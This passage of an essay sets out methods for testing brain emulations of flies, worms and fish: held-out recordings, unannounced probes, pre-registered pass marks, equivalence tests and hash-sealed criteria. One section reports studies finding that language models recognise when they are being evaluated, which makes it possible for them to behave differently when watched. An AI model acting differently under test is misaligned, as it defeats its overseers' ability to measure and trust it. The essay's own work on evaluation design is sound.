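TAXIS revealed a weakness in a forecasting model called TiDE, which did poorly because the stimulus information it relied on was unlike anything in its training. However, TAXIS is public along with the rest of the dataset, so it stays held out only if builders choose not to train on it. The benchmark also has fewer independent cases than it appears to, because it scores a 32-step forecast from every possible starting point, and each forecast shares 31 steps with the next.

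The Sensorium competitions set a similar task for mice. In the 2023 edition, entrants predicted activity in the visual cortex of mice watching videos. Lueckmann and colleagues note that the recordings cover less than 0.1 percent of the neurons in the mouse's brain. Testing a model on held-out recordings can show whether it has overfitted to the recorded neurons, but can't reveal errors in the rest of the brain.

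Even when a test stays secret, a score on it can depend on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, keeps some of its tasks hidden. The same model could score much higher on those hidden tasks if the software helped it keep track of what it had already tried.

After the freeze, nobody may change the emulation. The same rule should apply to the brain-body interface, because a builder who adjusted it could improve an emulated fly's results on the hidden tests without changing its brain. The assessor should also run the emulation on its own computers, because a builder who hosted it would receive the hidden stimuli and could keep a copy.

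### Recording after the freeze

Hiding a dataset does little good if the same result is already published. A builder who has read the literature knows that sugar makes a fly extend its proboscis, and an AI builder may have read nearly all of it. An assessor who wants hidden data therefore has to record new animals after the freeze. CASP releases a protein's sequence and withholds its structure. An assessor could similarly release an animal's scan and withhold its behaviour.

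The builder can still roughly predict new recordings of a well-known behaviour. A new batch of flies will extend the proboscis to sugar just as the old ones did, so the builder lacks only details such as how quickly these flies responded and how much they varied. To hide the result itself, the assessor has to choose conditions that nobody has published, such as an unusual combination of hunger, temperature and sugar concentration. This is still a held-out test, because the builder expects this kind of test.

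If an emulation is supposed to match one particular animal, the assessor can't make new recordings after the scan. The ZAPBench team recorded the fish's activity first and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope, a process the fish can't survive. For such an emulation, the assessor has to make the hidden recordings before the scan and keep them from the builders. Nobody can add to them later, so every query uses up some of a fixed supply. Testing the emulation against other fish can show that it behaves like a normal zebrafish, but not that it behaves like the scanned fish. A human emulation made from a preserved brain would have the same limitation.

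### What to hold out

An assessor can hold out trials, individual animals, behaviours or whole species. Each supports a different conclusion:

| Held out | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | The emulation predicts more of the same from the same animals | It may have fitted the quirks of those animals |
| Individuals | It matches animals of this kind in the tested conditions | It may be wrong in other conditions |
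| Behaviours | It works beyond the behaviours that shaped it | The building method may suit only this species |
| Species | The method works on a brain that played no part in its development | Human brains may differ in ways that matter |

Held-out trials are the easiest test to set up and the least informative. If a builder fits a mouse emulation to odd-numbered maze runs and the assessor tests it on even-numbered ones, the emulation may score well only because each mouse tends to repeat itself. Testing on different mice removes this problem, but the number of mice then limits how precise the result can be.

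Holding out behaviours is a better test of whether the emulation has the right mechanism. An assessor could list 30 behaviours, choose ten by lottery to hold out, and reveal the other 20 to the builder. If the emulation passed all ten, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that it would pass at least about 74 percent of similar behaviours. The assessor would learn little about other behaviours if all ten were kinds of walking. The lottery has to happen before the builder starts work, because otherwise the builder may already have tuned the emulation to the held-out behaviours.

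People would rely on the building method in a human emulation, and only a held-out species tests that method directly. Builders might develop their method on worms, fish and flies, freeze it, and then apply it once to a mouse. They should receive only the kinds of data about the mouse that they could also get from a person.

The small number of species limits what anyone can conclude. If an assessor chose four species at random, a method that works on only 47 percent of species would still pass all four about 5 percent of the time. To rule out, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a method that fails on one species in ten, the assessor would need 29 held-out species without a single failure. A second species of fly or worm would be cheaper to add than another animal with a brain like a mouse's, but success with it would support a much smaller extrapolation.

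A held-out species is also hard to replace. Once one laboratory publishes its attempt to emulate a mouse, every other laboratory can see what went wrong and change its own method. The mouse results then shape methods across the field, even for builders who have never worked on a mouse.

### Artificial brains as a source of fresh tests

Artificial brain tissue could supply far more test cases than nature does. Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* proposes a challenge in which entrants reconstruct virtual tissue from simulated data. An extended version of Netmorph, a program that simulates how neurons develop, generates the tissue. The organisers score a reconstruction's structure, its activity over time, and how well it performs the original tissue's task. They plan a series of increasingly realistic challenges and explain the simplifications made in each.

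Using artificial brains avoids several of the difficulties with animals. The organisers can generate a new circuit for every submission, so they never have to reuse a test. They can check the internal mechanism directly, and the answers aren't in any journal. Producing 29 artificial brains would also be easy compared with collecting connectomes and recordings from 29 species.

But 29 brains from one generator are more like 29 individuals of one invented species than 29 species, because they all follow the generator's rules for how neurons grow, connect and signal. If the generator leaves out neuropeptides, a method that ignores them can pass every time. Builders who have the software could also generate as much practice tissue as they like and train a method to recognise the generator's patterns. The organisers could hide some of the rules or have several independent groups write generators,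 but every generator would still be limited to known biology.

Carboncopies presents the challenge as a way to test methods before anyone applies them to real neuroscience data, and the challenge seems best suited to that use. A method that can't recover a simple circuit from clean data is unlikely to succeed with a mouse, so failures would be informative. However, a method that relies on some regularity of real brains that the artificial tissue lacks could fail the challenge and still work on animals.

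## What do unannounced probes add?

In a held-out test, the builder has not seen the data but still knows what kind of test to prepare for. With an unannounced probe, the builder does not learn even the kind of test until the emulation is frozen. Suppose the builder of an emulated fly knows that the suite covers feeding. Fifty new feeding trials would show whether the emulation had merely fitted the old ones. Testing whether the fly tries to climb across a gap would show whether the emulation works outside the range the builder prepared for.

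Whether an experiment surprises a builder or only serves as another held-out test depends on which kinds of perturbation the builder already expects. If a suite's rules mention silencing neurons, as OpenWorm's published list of perturbations does, silencing a new neuron only adds more held-out data. Collins's *Model Organisms for Whole-Brain Emulation* describes a proposed worm project that would use light to perturb neurons in many combinations, in tens of thousands of worms, and fit its model to the recordings. An assessor would have to try something else, such as hunger or rough ground, to surprise that project's builders.

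### The Volkswagen road tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a known emissions test because their software detected it. The test was a standard, fixed driving pattern that a car follows on rollers in a laboratory, and the software kept emissions of nitrogen oxides low while it lasted. Repeating the test on more cars would not have exposed this, even if the results had been kept secret, because the software would have detected the test every time.

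The test that exposed it was fairly simple. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the researchers drove varied routes in California, took one car on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, and also tested two of the cars in a laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much as the US standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* reports that the third car, a BMW, passed the same road test, so it was possible for a diesel car to pass.

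Cars normally emit somewhat more on the road than in the laboratory. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Dan Carder of the West Virginia team said that average road emissions three to four times the laboratory level would not be surprising. Both Volkswagens exceeded that range, one of them by a lot. An assessor of emulations likewise has to decide, before running an unannounced probe, how much worse an emulation may do on it than on the known tests.

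The project was also cheap, with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). Volkswagen had to recall about 482,000 cars, according to the West Virginia Press Association.

Emulations are harder to test with unannounced probes than vehicles are, because there is no equivalent of an emissions standard to compare them with. An assessor who puts an emulated fly in front of a gap must first find out what real flies do at a gap.

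### Six kinds of probe

Published experiments on worms and flies suggest at least six kinds of probe:

| Kind of probe | Worm | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing or activating a neuron | Activate the touch neurons during a turn | Silence neurons that help judge distance |
| Mutant strain | Remove a gene active in one pair of neurons | Remove a hormone receptor |
| Hunger | Three hours without food | A day without food |
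| Conflicting cues | An attractive smell beyond a toxic barrier | Sugar together with a bitter taste |
| Unfamiliar terrain | A field of tiny pillars | Gaps too wide to cross |
| Long spell without a task | A smell that leads to no food | Days in an empty arena |

Silencing and activating neurons can reveal that a model produces the right response through the wrong mechanism. Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate the neurons that sense gentle touch. Worms were less likely to back up in response if they were turning than if they were crawling forward. When the researchers also silenced three types of neuron involved in turning, the difference disappeared. Activating AVA, a neuron further along the path to the muscles, made worms back up whether they were turning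 or not. An emulated worm could have the right average response to touch without reproducing any of these results.

A cruder probe is to remove the whole brain. According to *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, a headless fly can right itself and will groom in response to dust, but it doesn't walk, apart from a few steps when prodded. If an emulated fly keeps walking normally after the assessor deletes its brain, the walk must come from the body model or the brain-body interface.

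The best example of a surprising probe may be an experiment that combined terrain with mutants. Rosero and Bai (2026), in *AFD thermosensory neurons mediate tactile-dependent locomotion modulation in C. elegans*, let worms explore chambers full of tiny pillars for an hour, then filmed them in a zone that was identical in every chamber. Worms moved about 40 percent faster there if the pillars in the rest of the chamber had the same layout as those in the zone. The effect depended on AFD, a pair of neurons known for sensing temperature, even though the chambers had no temperature differences. Destroying AFD abolished the effect, and a mutation in gcy-18, a gene active only in those neurons, cut the difference in speed from 35 percent to 3. A mutation in gcy-8, a gene that matters more for sensing temperature, left it at 29 percent.

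Before this result was published, few builders would have thought to tune a temperature neuron to a touch test. Now any builder can read about it and everything else in the table. An assessor should therefore use published experiments as templates for new ones.

Mutants are a plentiful source of probes. *High-throughput behavioural phenotyping of 25 C. elegans disease models including patient-specific mutations* used a standard 16-minute recording and found behavioural differences in all 25 strains. But a mutant is a fair probe only if the emulation represents what the missing gene does.

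Hunger changes how animals weigh one cue against another. In *Intestine-to-neuronal signaling alters risk-taking behaviors in food-deprived Caenorhabditis elegans*, Matty, Lau and colleagues (2022) put a barrier of toxic copper between worms and an attractive smell. About 20 percent of well-fed worms crossed it. More crossed after two hours without food, and the effect was strongest at three hours. Returning the worms to food for three hours reversed the effect. Without the copper, hungry worms were no more likely than fed ones to go to the smell, so hunger seems to have weakened their aversion to copper rather than strengthened their attraction to the smell. An emulation that simply moved more when hungry would not reproduce this pattern.

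Hunger increases movement in flies. *Nutritional state-dependent modulation of insulin-producing cells in Drosophila* (Bisen, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) reports a median walking speed of 0.3 millimetres per second in fed flies and 1.9 after 24 hours without food. An assessor could make this probe more discriminating by silencing neurons at the same time. *Regulation of starvation-induced hyperactivity by insulin and glucagon signaling in adult Drosophila* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that silencing a small group of neurons with the receptor AKHR stopped starved flies from becoming restless but not from eating more. With the same neurons silenced, a faithful emulation of a starved fly should also eat more without becoming restless.

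Terrain can bring out abilities that flat ground never requires. Flies can climb across gaps up to 1.7 times their body length and usually turn back from wider ones, which they recognise by how the far side appears to move as they approach. Triphan, Nern and colleagues (2016), in *A screen for constituents of motor control and decision making in Drosophila*, silenced either of two types of visual neuron, and the flies made more attempts at gaps they could not cross. Activating those neurons made flies turn back from gaps they could have crossed. Worms can also move in unexpected ways. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2008), in *Enhanced Caenorhabditis elegans Locomotion in a Structured Microfluidic Environment*, put worms in fluid among regularly spaced posts, and the worms moved up to ten times faster, with a gait that combined swimming and crawling.

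Leaving an emulation alone for a long time tests whether it has anything like an animal's internal rhythms. For *Capturing continuous, long timescale behavioral changes in Drosophila melanogaster postural data*, McKenzie-Smith, Wolf and colleagues (2025) filmed 47 flies in featureless arenas for up to seven days. The flies became more active in the hours before the lights came on, which an emulation with no internal clock would fail to reproduce. Worms follow an attractive smell even when it leads to no food, but *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis* explains that they eventually get used to the smell and explore elsewhere. An emulated worm that cannot learn in this way might stay near the smell indefinitely.

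### Running the probe on animals and emulation

The assessor has to run each probe on living animals as well as on the emulation, and compare the two without favouring either. One procedure would be:

1. The builder hands over the frozen emulation, including its brain-body interface, and the assessor installs it on independent computers.
2. The assessor draws a probe by lottery and writes down the stimulus, its timing, the animal's starting state and what to measure.
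3. One team runs the probe on animals and another runs it on the emulation, with the same number of trials. Each team also runs untreated controls, and neither sees the other's results.
4. Software converts all the results to the same format, removes the labels and shuffles the files.
5. A scorer who doesn't know which files came from animals measures the probe's effect in each.

*Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila* (Cande, Namiki and colleagues, 2018) provides a good template for the trials. The researchers filmed 12 flies at a time while switching a red light on for 15 seconds and off for 45, 30 times over. The light activated chosen neurons in six of the flies. The other six were genetically identical but had not eaten a substance needed for the light to activate those neurons, so any response seen in both groups had to come from the light itself. The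 matching control for an emulation would see the light without having its neurons activated.

The starting state matters because it can change the effect of activating a neuron. Cande and colleagues found that this effect often depended on what the fly had been doing just before. In worms, Kumar and colleagues used a system that tracked each animal and switched on the stimulating light as soon as it began a turn. An assessor would need to use the same trigger for the emulated worm, because stimulation at random times would mostly occur while it was crawling forward.

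The assessor also has to compare the emulation with animals of the strain it emulates. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* describes an experiment in which wild worms crossed a repellent stripe to reach an attractive smell, while worms of the standard laboratory strain generally did not. A faithful emulation of one strain could therefore fail a test based on the other.

Blind scoring takes care because anyone can tell a film of a fly from a computer animation. McKenzie-Smith and colleagues reduced their videos to the positions of 14 points on the fly's body, and an assessor could do the same with the emulation. But real tracking data contains jitter and gaps, so perfectly smooth tracks would reveal which data came from the emulation. To avoid this, the assessor could render the emulation as video and run the same tracking software on both. For worms, *Powerful and interpretable behavioural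 features for quantitative phenotyping of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Javer, Ripoll-Sánchez and Brown, 2018) offers a common set of movement measures.

The scorer should compare changes as well as final values. Suppose hunger makes real flies walk six times as fast. If an emulated fly walks 20 percent too slowly when fed but also speeds up sixfold when hungry, its response to hunger is right, even though its speed is wrong in both states. The ordinary tests of walking should already have caught the error in speed.

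### What thirty probes can show

If a model fails on a fraction f of all the probes in some defined collection, and the assessor draws n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

For a model that fails on 10 percent of probes, 30 draws give 1 − 0.9^30, or about 0.96. The table gives some other cases:

| | 10 probes | 30 probes | 100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
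| Chance of exposing a model that fails on 10% | 0.65 | 0.96 | Over 0.999 |
| Chance of exposing a model that fails on 5% | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Chance of exposing a model that fails on 1% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Highest plausible failure rate after no failures | 26% | 9.5% | 3% |

The last row gives the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). An emulation that passes all 30 probes would therefore probably fail fewer than about one in ten such probes.

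These figures assume that a faithful emulation never fails, but animals vary. If each probe wrongly fails a faithful emulation 5 percent of the time, it has a 79 percent chance of failing at least one of the 30. If the assessor allowed up to three failures, a faithful emulation would pass about 94 percent of the time, but a model that truly fails on 10 percent of probes would also pass about 35 percent of the time. Repeating each failed probe on new animals and counting only the failures that recur is better. If the false failures are independent, a faithful emulation would have only a 7 percent chance of failing any of the 30.

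The calculation is also invalid if the assessor doesn't draw the probes at random. People tend to choose experiments that are cheap or already familiar, and builders can guess those. Random drawing prevents this but requires a list, and nobody can list everything a fly might do. The assessor could instead list every combination of 50 types of neuron to silence, four lengths of time without food, five terrains and three temperatures, which makes 3,000 probes. The result would then apply only to those 3,000, which don't cover courtship, for example.

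Random probes are also poor at finding rare failures. If an emulation goes wrong in only one condition in 1,000, 30 probes have a 3 percent chance of finding it. Road tests easily caught Volkswagen's cars because the cars exceeded the emissions standard in ordinary driving, but they would probably have missed software that misbehaved only on one particular bridge. When a rare failure would be serious, such as a seizure, the assessor should look for it deliberately and report those probes separately, because including them would distort the estimated failure rate.

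### Software that recognises a test

Volkswagen's software had to recognise only one fixed driving cycle, but language models can recognise many kinds of test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify tests of its alignment and, often, their exact purpose. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from evaluations or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied represented evaluation prompts and real-use prompts differently inside their networks.

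Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test, but not whether recognising it changes their behaviour. However, they cite several experiments in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

Test recognition is a much smaller worry for the emulated fly itself, since flies presumably have no concept of a test and a faithful copy wouldn't either. But the software around the emulation could recognise a test, as Volkswagen's did. An interface that detected a red light going on for 15 seconds and off for 45 could switch to a stored response. The assessor can make this harder by varying the timing, removing telltale file names and inspecting the interface's code.

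An AI builder might also recognise that an assessor is watching and follow the rules more carefully than usual. The assessor could respond by auditing randomly chosen emulations from the company's ordinary work, without telling the builder which ones. An emulated human would be harder to surprise with a test than an emulated fly, because people often notice when someone is testing them.

### Declaring the scope and hiding the content

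Unannounced probes are hard to keep supplying because each one surprises builders only once. *Multi‐Modal Locomotion of Caenorhabditis elegans by Magnetic Reconfiguration of 3D Microtopography* describes tiny pillars that bend and twist in a magnetic field, which would let an assessor create new terrain easily. But after the first such test, builders would know to expect pillars, so each new layout would be a held-out test rather than an unannounced probe. The assessor can get more from each probe by testing all the competing emulations in the same round, before any builder sees the results.

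Some probes also test behaviour that the emulation's builders never claimed to reproduce. When worms go without food, the signal that makes them cross copper seems to come from the gut. An emulation of the nervous system alone could therefore fail this probe even if every neuron were right. The seven-day recordings of flies have a similar problem. The food was poor, the arenas were warm, and half the flies had died by the fifth day, so a builder could reasonably object to a test of how well the emulated fly imitates starvation and heat stress.

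The assessor can declare the scope of the probes while keeping their content secret, which answers builders who may say it is unfair to fail them on a test they couldn't prepare for. The scope might cover an adult fly, for up to two days, with or without food for the last 24 hours, on any solid surface, and with any one type of neuron silenced. The builder would know that hunger and terrain might matter, but not that the assessor will starve the fly, silence its AKHR neurons and put it in front of a gap. The Volkswagen test was fair in the same sense, because everyone knew the cars were for driving on roads, even if nobody had announced the route.

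If the scope is very narrow, builders can guess most of the probes and tune to them, so the assessor should keep it broad enough that preparing for every combination would be impractical. Builders also have a reason to ask for a narrow scope, because it makes failure less likely. The assessor could set a minimum scope and list the builder's exclusions on the certificate, so that customers know, for example, that nobody tested the emulated fly when it was hungry.

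Builders might also suspect the assessor of choosing probes that a particular emulation would fail. The lottery helps with this, and so would a sealed list of probes that the assessor deposits before the freeze and opens afterwards. A probe that a second group of healthy animals also fails shouldn't count against an emulation.

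## What do pre-registered criteria fix, and what do they leave open?

Unannounced probes stop a builder from preparing for the test, but someone still has to decide whether the emulation passed. An assessor who chooses the rule for passing after seeing the results can usually find a sensible-sounding one that gives the answer they want. A pre-registered criterion is a pass mark and an analysis that the assessor fixes and records before anyone knows the result.

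The assessor should fix at least seven things before the freeze:

| What to fix | Example for an emulated fly | False pass that this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed scope | An adult fly, fed or up to a day without food | Dropping hunger from the claim after the hungry fly fails |
| Measures | Time from touching sugar to feeding | Scoring whether the fly feeds because it feeds too late |
| Pass marks | Average within 50 milliseconds of real flies | Moving the mark to just beyond the result |
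| Number of attempts | One frozen emulation, tested once | Reporting the best of 20 variants |
| Exclusions | Drop a trial only if the recording fails | Discarding trials in which the emulation stood still |
| Analysis | The scoring code itself | Trying several analyses and keeping one that passes |
| What counts as failure | A missed mark, a crash or a missing result | Calling a failure a partial success |

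Small choices multiply if the assessor leaves them open. Two possible measures, three exclusion rules and two analyses give 12 ways to score the same fly, and each extra one gives an unfaithful emulation another chance to pass.

### Do registered criteria change the results?

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had registered in advance, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main thing the trial set out to change. All 25 later trials registered before publication, which meant naming a primary outcome, and two (8 percent) found a significant benefit.

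Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported almost half of the trials as successes.

But Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The timing also weakens the case for registration as the cause. The registry opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials on their list had received their first funding before then, so many had probably started before they could register.

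Psychology shows a similar gap. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard papers. It found support for the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the standard papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. The two groups weren't matched by topic, and researchers may prefer registered reports for ideas they are less sure of. The format also changes two things at once, fixing the plan and removing the journal's preference for positive results.

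*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to isolating the effect of the plan by excluding registered reports and matching 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. However, they had larger samples, which detect real effects more often, and this may have hidden some reduction in false positives. Still, the comparison suggests that filing a plan has much less effect than having somebody review it and commit to publishing the result either way. An assessor should therefore publish every failure and have outsiders review the criteria.

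### When people depart from the plan

Registration also does little if nobody checks that researchers followed the plan. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined 38 plans from early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and set aside 11 because they couldn't identify the final version or it lacked basic details. Researchers followed the plan completely in two of the remaining 27 studies and disclosed every change in another. In the other 24, they failed to fully disclose at least one departure, most often in the analysis or the exclusions.

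Many departures from a pre-registered plan are harmless, and some improve a study. In one harmless case, a team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and said so. If a change isn't disclosed, readers can't tell whether it was harmless.

Departures from registered plans are common in medicine too. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier reviews, almost all of clinical research, and estimated that 29 to 37 percent of studies had a mismatch in a primary outcome and 50 to 75 percent had one in a secondary outcome. These figures include changes that the researchers disclosed, because many of the reviews didn't separate them from undisclosed ones. The article also mentions a trial in which journals sent peer reviewers information about a study's registration, which did not reduce mismatches.

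An assessor of emulations can enforce a pre-registered plan more easily than a journal can, because software does most of the scoring. If the assessor registers the code and runs it unchanged on the animal and emulation data, few departures from the plan could go unnoticed. If the code turns out to have a bug, the assessor can publish both the original and corrected results.

### A dispute that registration did not settle

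People who follow a careful plan may still disagree about what the result means. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two rival theories of consciousness and neutral researchers. Integrated information theory (IIT) ties consciousness to how strongly a network influences itself, and predicts that it will be found mainly toward the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) ties it to the broadcasting of information across the brain, with a central role for the prefrontal cortex. Leading figures from both camps co-wrote the protocol, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two years before the final paper.

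*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a consortium's test of the two theories. The consortium pre-registered each theory's predictions and what would count as a pass or a failure. It then recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For two of the three recording methods, they refined the analysis on a third of the participants and tested the predictions on the rest.

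Both theories failed important tests. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but they didn't. GNWT predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern in the main analysis, although the same method found it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain.

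IIT's supporters nevertheless read the results as favouring their theory overall. They attributed the missing synchrony to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the team had relaxed a registered rule for choosing electrodes. Ferrante and colleagues say that restricting the analysis to activated electrodes gave similar results. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, GNWT's supporters published their own interpretation of the data. The consortium declined to give a verdict, and the New York Times (2025) reported that the study had run into the conflicts its organisers had hoped to avoid.

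Because the predictions were registered, neither camp could deny having made the ones that failed. The consortium had also decided beforehand which predictions mattered most, but it had no formal method for combining the results into an overall judgement. Its rules were lenient enough that IIT passed the test of whether the brain maintains an image's content over time, even though information about the image's orientation faded early. The tests concerned where in the brain each theory should apply, so supporters could revise that part and keep the theory's mathematical core.

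A builder whose emulated fly fails could similarly argue that the recordings were too sparse, or that the brain was right and the interface was wrong. The assessor can address some of these arguments in advance by registering how much data each test needs and stating that too little data means no certificate. The assessor should also register a rule for combining the tests, such as passing nine of ten measures and missing the tenth by no more than twice the allowed margin. The assessor's task is easier than judging a theory, because it only requires deciding whether to issue a certificate. That decision won't settle whether the building method is sound.

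### No significant difference is not a pass

If an emulation passes whenever a statistical test finds no significant difference from real animals, the builder benefits from poor data. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the builder. The assessor sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference, and the emulation passes only if the data rule out anything larger.

Suppose zebrafish larvae start to turn an average of 400 milliseconds after their surroundings move, with a standard deviation between larvae of 100 milliseconds. The assessor sets the margin at half the standard deviation, or 50 milliseconds. If the larvae's times follow a bell curve, an emulation that averages 450 milliseconds would be slower than about 69 percent of real larvae, which the assessor judges to be just tolerable.

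Now suppose the emulation averages 480 milliseconds, and its runs vary as much as the larvae do. The standard error of the difference is 100 × √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of larvae and also the number of emulated runs. The results depend on n and on the type of test:

| | Observed difference | Ordinary test | 90% confidence interval | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 larvae, 10 runs | 80 ms | No significant difference | 2 to 158 ms | Fail |
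| 100 larvae, 100 runs | 80 ms | Significant difference | 57 to 103 ms | Fail |
| 100 larvae, 100 runs | 20 ms | No significant difference | −3 to 43 ms | Pass |

The emulation passes the equivalence test only if the whole interval lies between −50 and 50. This amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one for being too slow and one for being too fast. An emulation whose true error equals the margin would therefore pass no more than about 5 percent of the time. With ten larvae, the ordinary test would miss a true difference of 80 milliseconds about 60 percent of the time. No emulation could pass the equivalence test with so few larvae, because the interval would extend past the margin even if the averages matched exactly.

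The builder now has a reason to want good data. An emulation with exactly the right average would need to be compared with nearly 90 larvae, using as many emulated runs, to have a 90 percent chance of passing. Emulated runs may be easy to produce, and with thousands of them about 45 larvae would be enough.

The margin has to come from separate, earlier data, and the assessor should record it in milliseconds. If the assessor registered only "half the standard deviation", noisy measurements from a careless laboratory would widen the margin and make the test easier to pass. Noise can also inflate a margin set in advance. If each larva had only one trial, the standard deviation of 100 milliseconds might combine a true spread between animals of 60 with trial-to-trial variation of 80, since 60² + 80² = 100². The proper margin would then be 30 milliseconds instead of 50. Averaging many trials for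 each larva would reveal the true spread.

Medical researchers use a one-sided version, called a non-inferiority test, to check whether a treatment is unacceptably worse than an existing one. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials, and 15 of the 17 with this design succeeded. They may have succeeded because the treatments were good or because the researchers chose generous margins. A high pass rate among emulations would be just as ambiguous unless the assessor had justified each margin.

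A faithful emulation that faces many such tests will probably fail one by chance, so the assessor needs either larger samples or a pre-registered allowance for failures.

### Keeping the criteria secret until the freeze

The main limit of pre-registration is that builders can still tune an emulation to a published criterion. If the criterion says that emulated larvae must turn within 50 milliseconds of the real average, a builder can add a delay to the brain-body interface to meet it. OpenWorm's ban on setting pass marks afterwards doesn't prevent this either.

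The assessor can avoid this by committing to criteria without revealing them. A cryptographic hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice nobody can reconstruct the file from it or make a different file that matches. The procedure would be:

1. The assessor puts the probe list, pass marks and scoring code into one file and adds a long random number.
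2. The assessor publishes the file's fingerprint, with the date, somewhere that neither side can alter.
3. The builder freezes the emulation and publishes its fingerprint too.
4. After the tests, the assessor releases the file, and anyone can check that its fingerprint matches.

The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only the name of one probe from a public list of 3,000, the builder could compute all 3,000 fingerprints in less than a second and see which one matched. The builder's own fingerprint lets the assessor prove that nobody swapped the emulation after the freeze.

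A published fingerprint of the criteria file doesn't stop someone from leaking the file. A dishonest assessor could also publish fingerprints for several sets of criteria and later open only the set that gives the result they want. The assessor should therefore publish one fingerprint for each round, and a round should be void if the assessor fails to open the file. Opening the file reveals the criteria, so the next round needs new ones.

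The assessor can publish the scope, the number of attempts and the rule for setting margins, and seal only the probes and the resulting margins. If the assessor draws the probes by public lottery after the freeze, there is no list to leak, but they still have to register the pool of probes and how the lottery picks from it.

### Who should write the criteria?

At least one builder, Eon Systems (the company behind the virtual fly), has offered to help write the criteria. In March 2026, it said it expected to share its framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations "in the medium-term future" and would ask for input. It did not appear to have published the framework by early October.

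Eon has useful experience, because few other groups have had to connect a fly's brain model to a body and decide by hand how strongly one should affect the other. But it also has a product to promote. A framework could favour Eon's fly without containing anything false, for example by giving much more weight to recognisable behaviour than to how the brain produces it. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies Foundation called for a scientific discussion of success criteria for specific emulation goals. Carboncopies doesn't sell emulations, but it promotes its own challenge for testing them, so it isn't neutral either.

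Cogitate offers a partial model. Supporters of the theories helped write the predictions and then had no part in collecting or analysing the data. Builders could similarly propose criteria and object to unfair ones before the criteria are frozen. An independent assessor would then make the final choice and run the tests. But Cogitate's two camps wanted different results, so each had a reason to challenge criteria that favoured the other, whereas companies that sell emulations might all prefer an easy suite. The group writing the criteria should therefore include experimenters who know how much real animals vary, and people who expect emulations to fail, such as the researchers who built the digital sphinx.

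Outsiders can't criticise criteria while they are sealed. A few reviewers could read the sealed file in confidence before the assessor publishes its fingerprint, but every additional reader makes a leak more likely. Reviewers who work for a builder, or expect to, should see only the public part.
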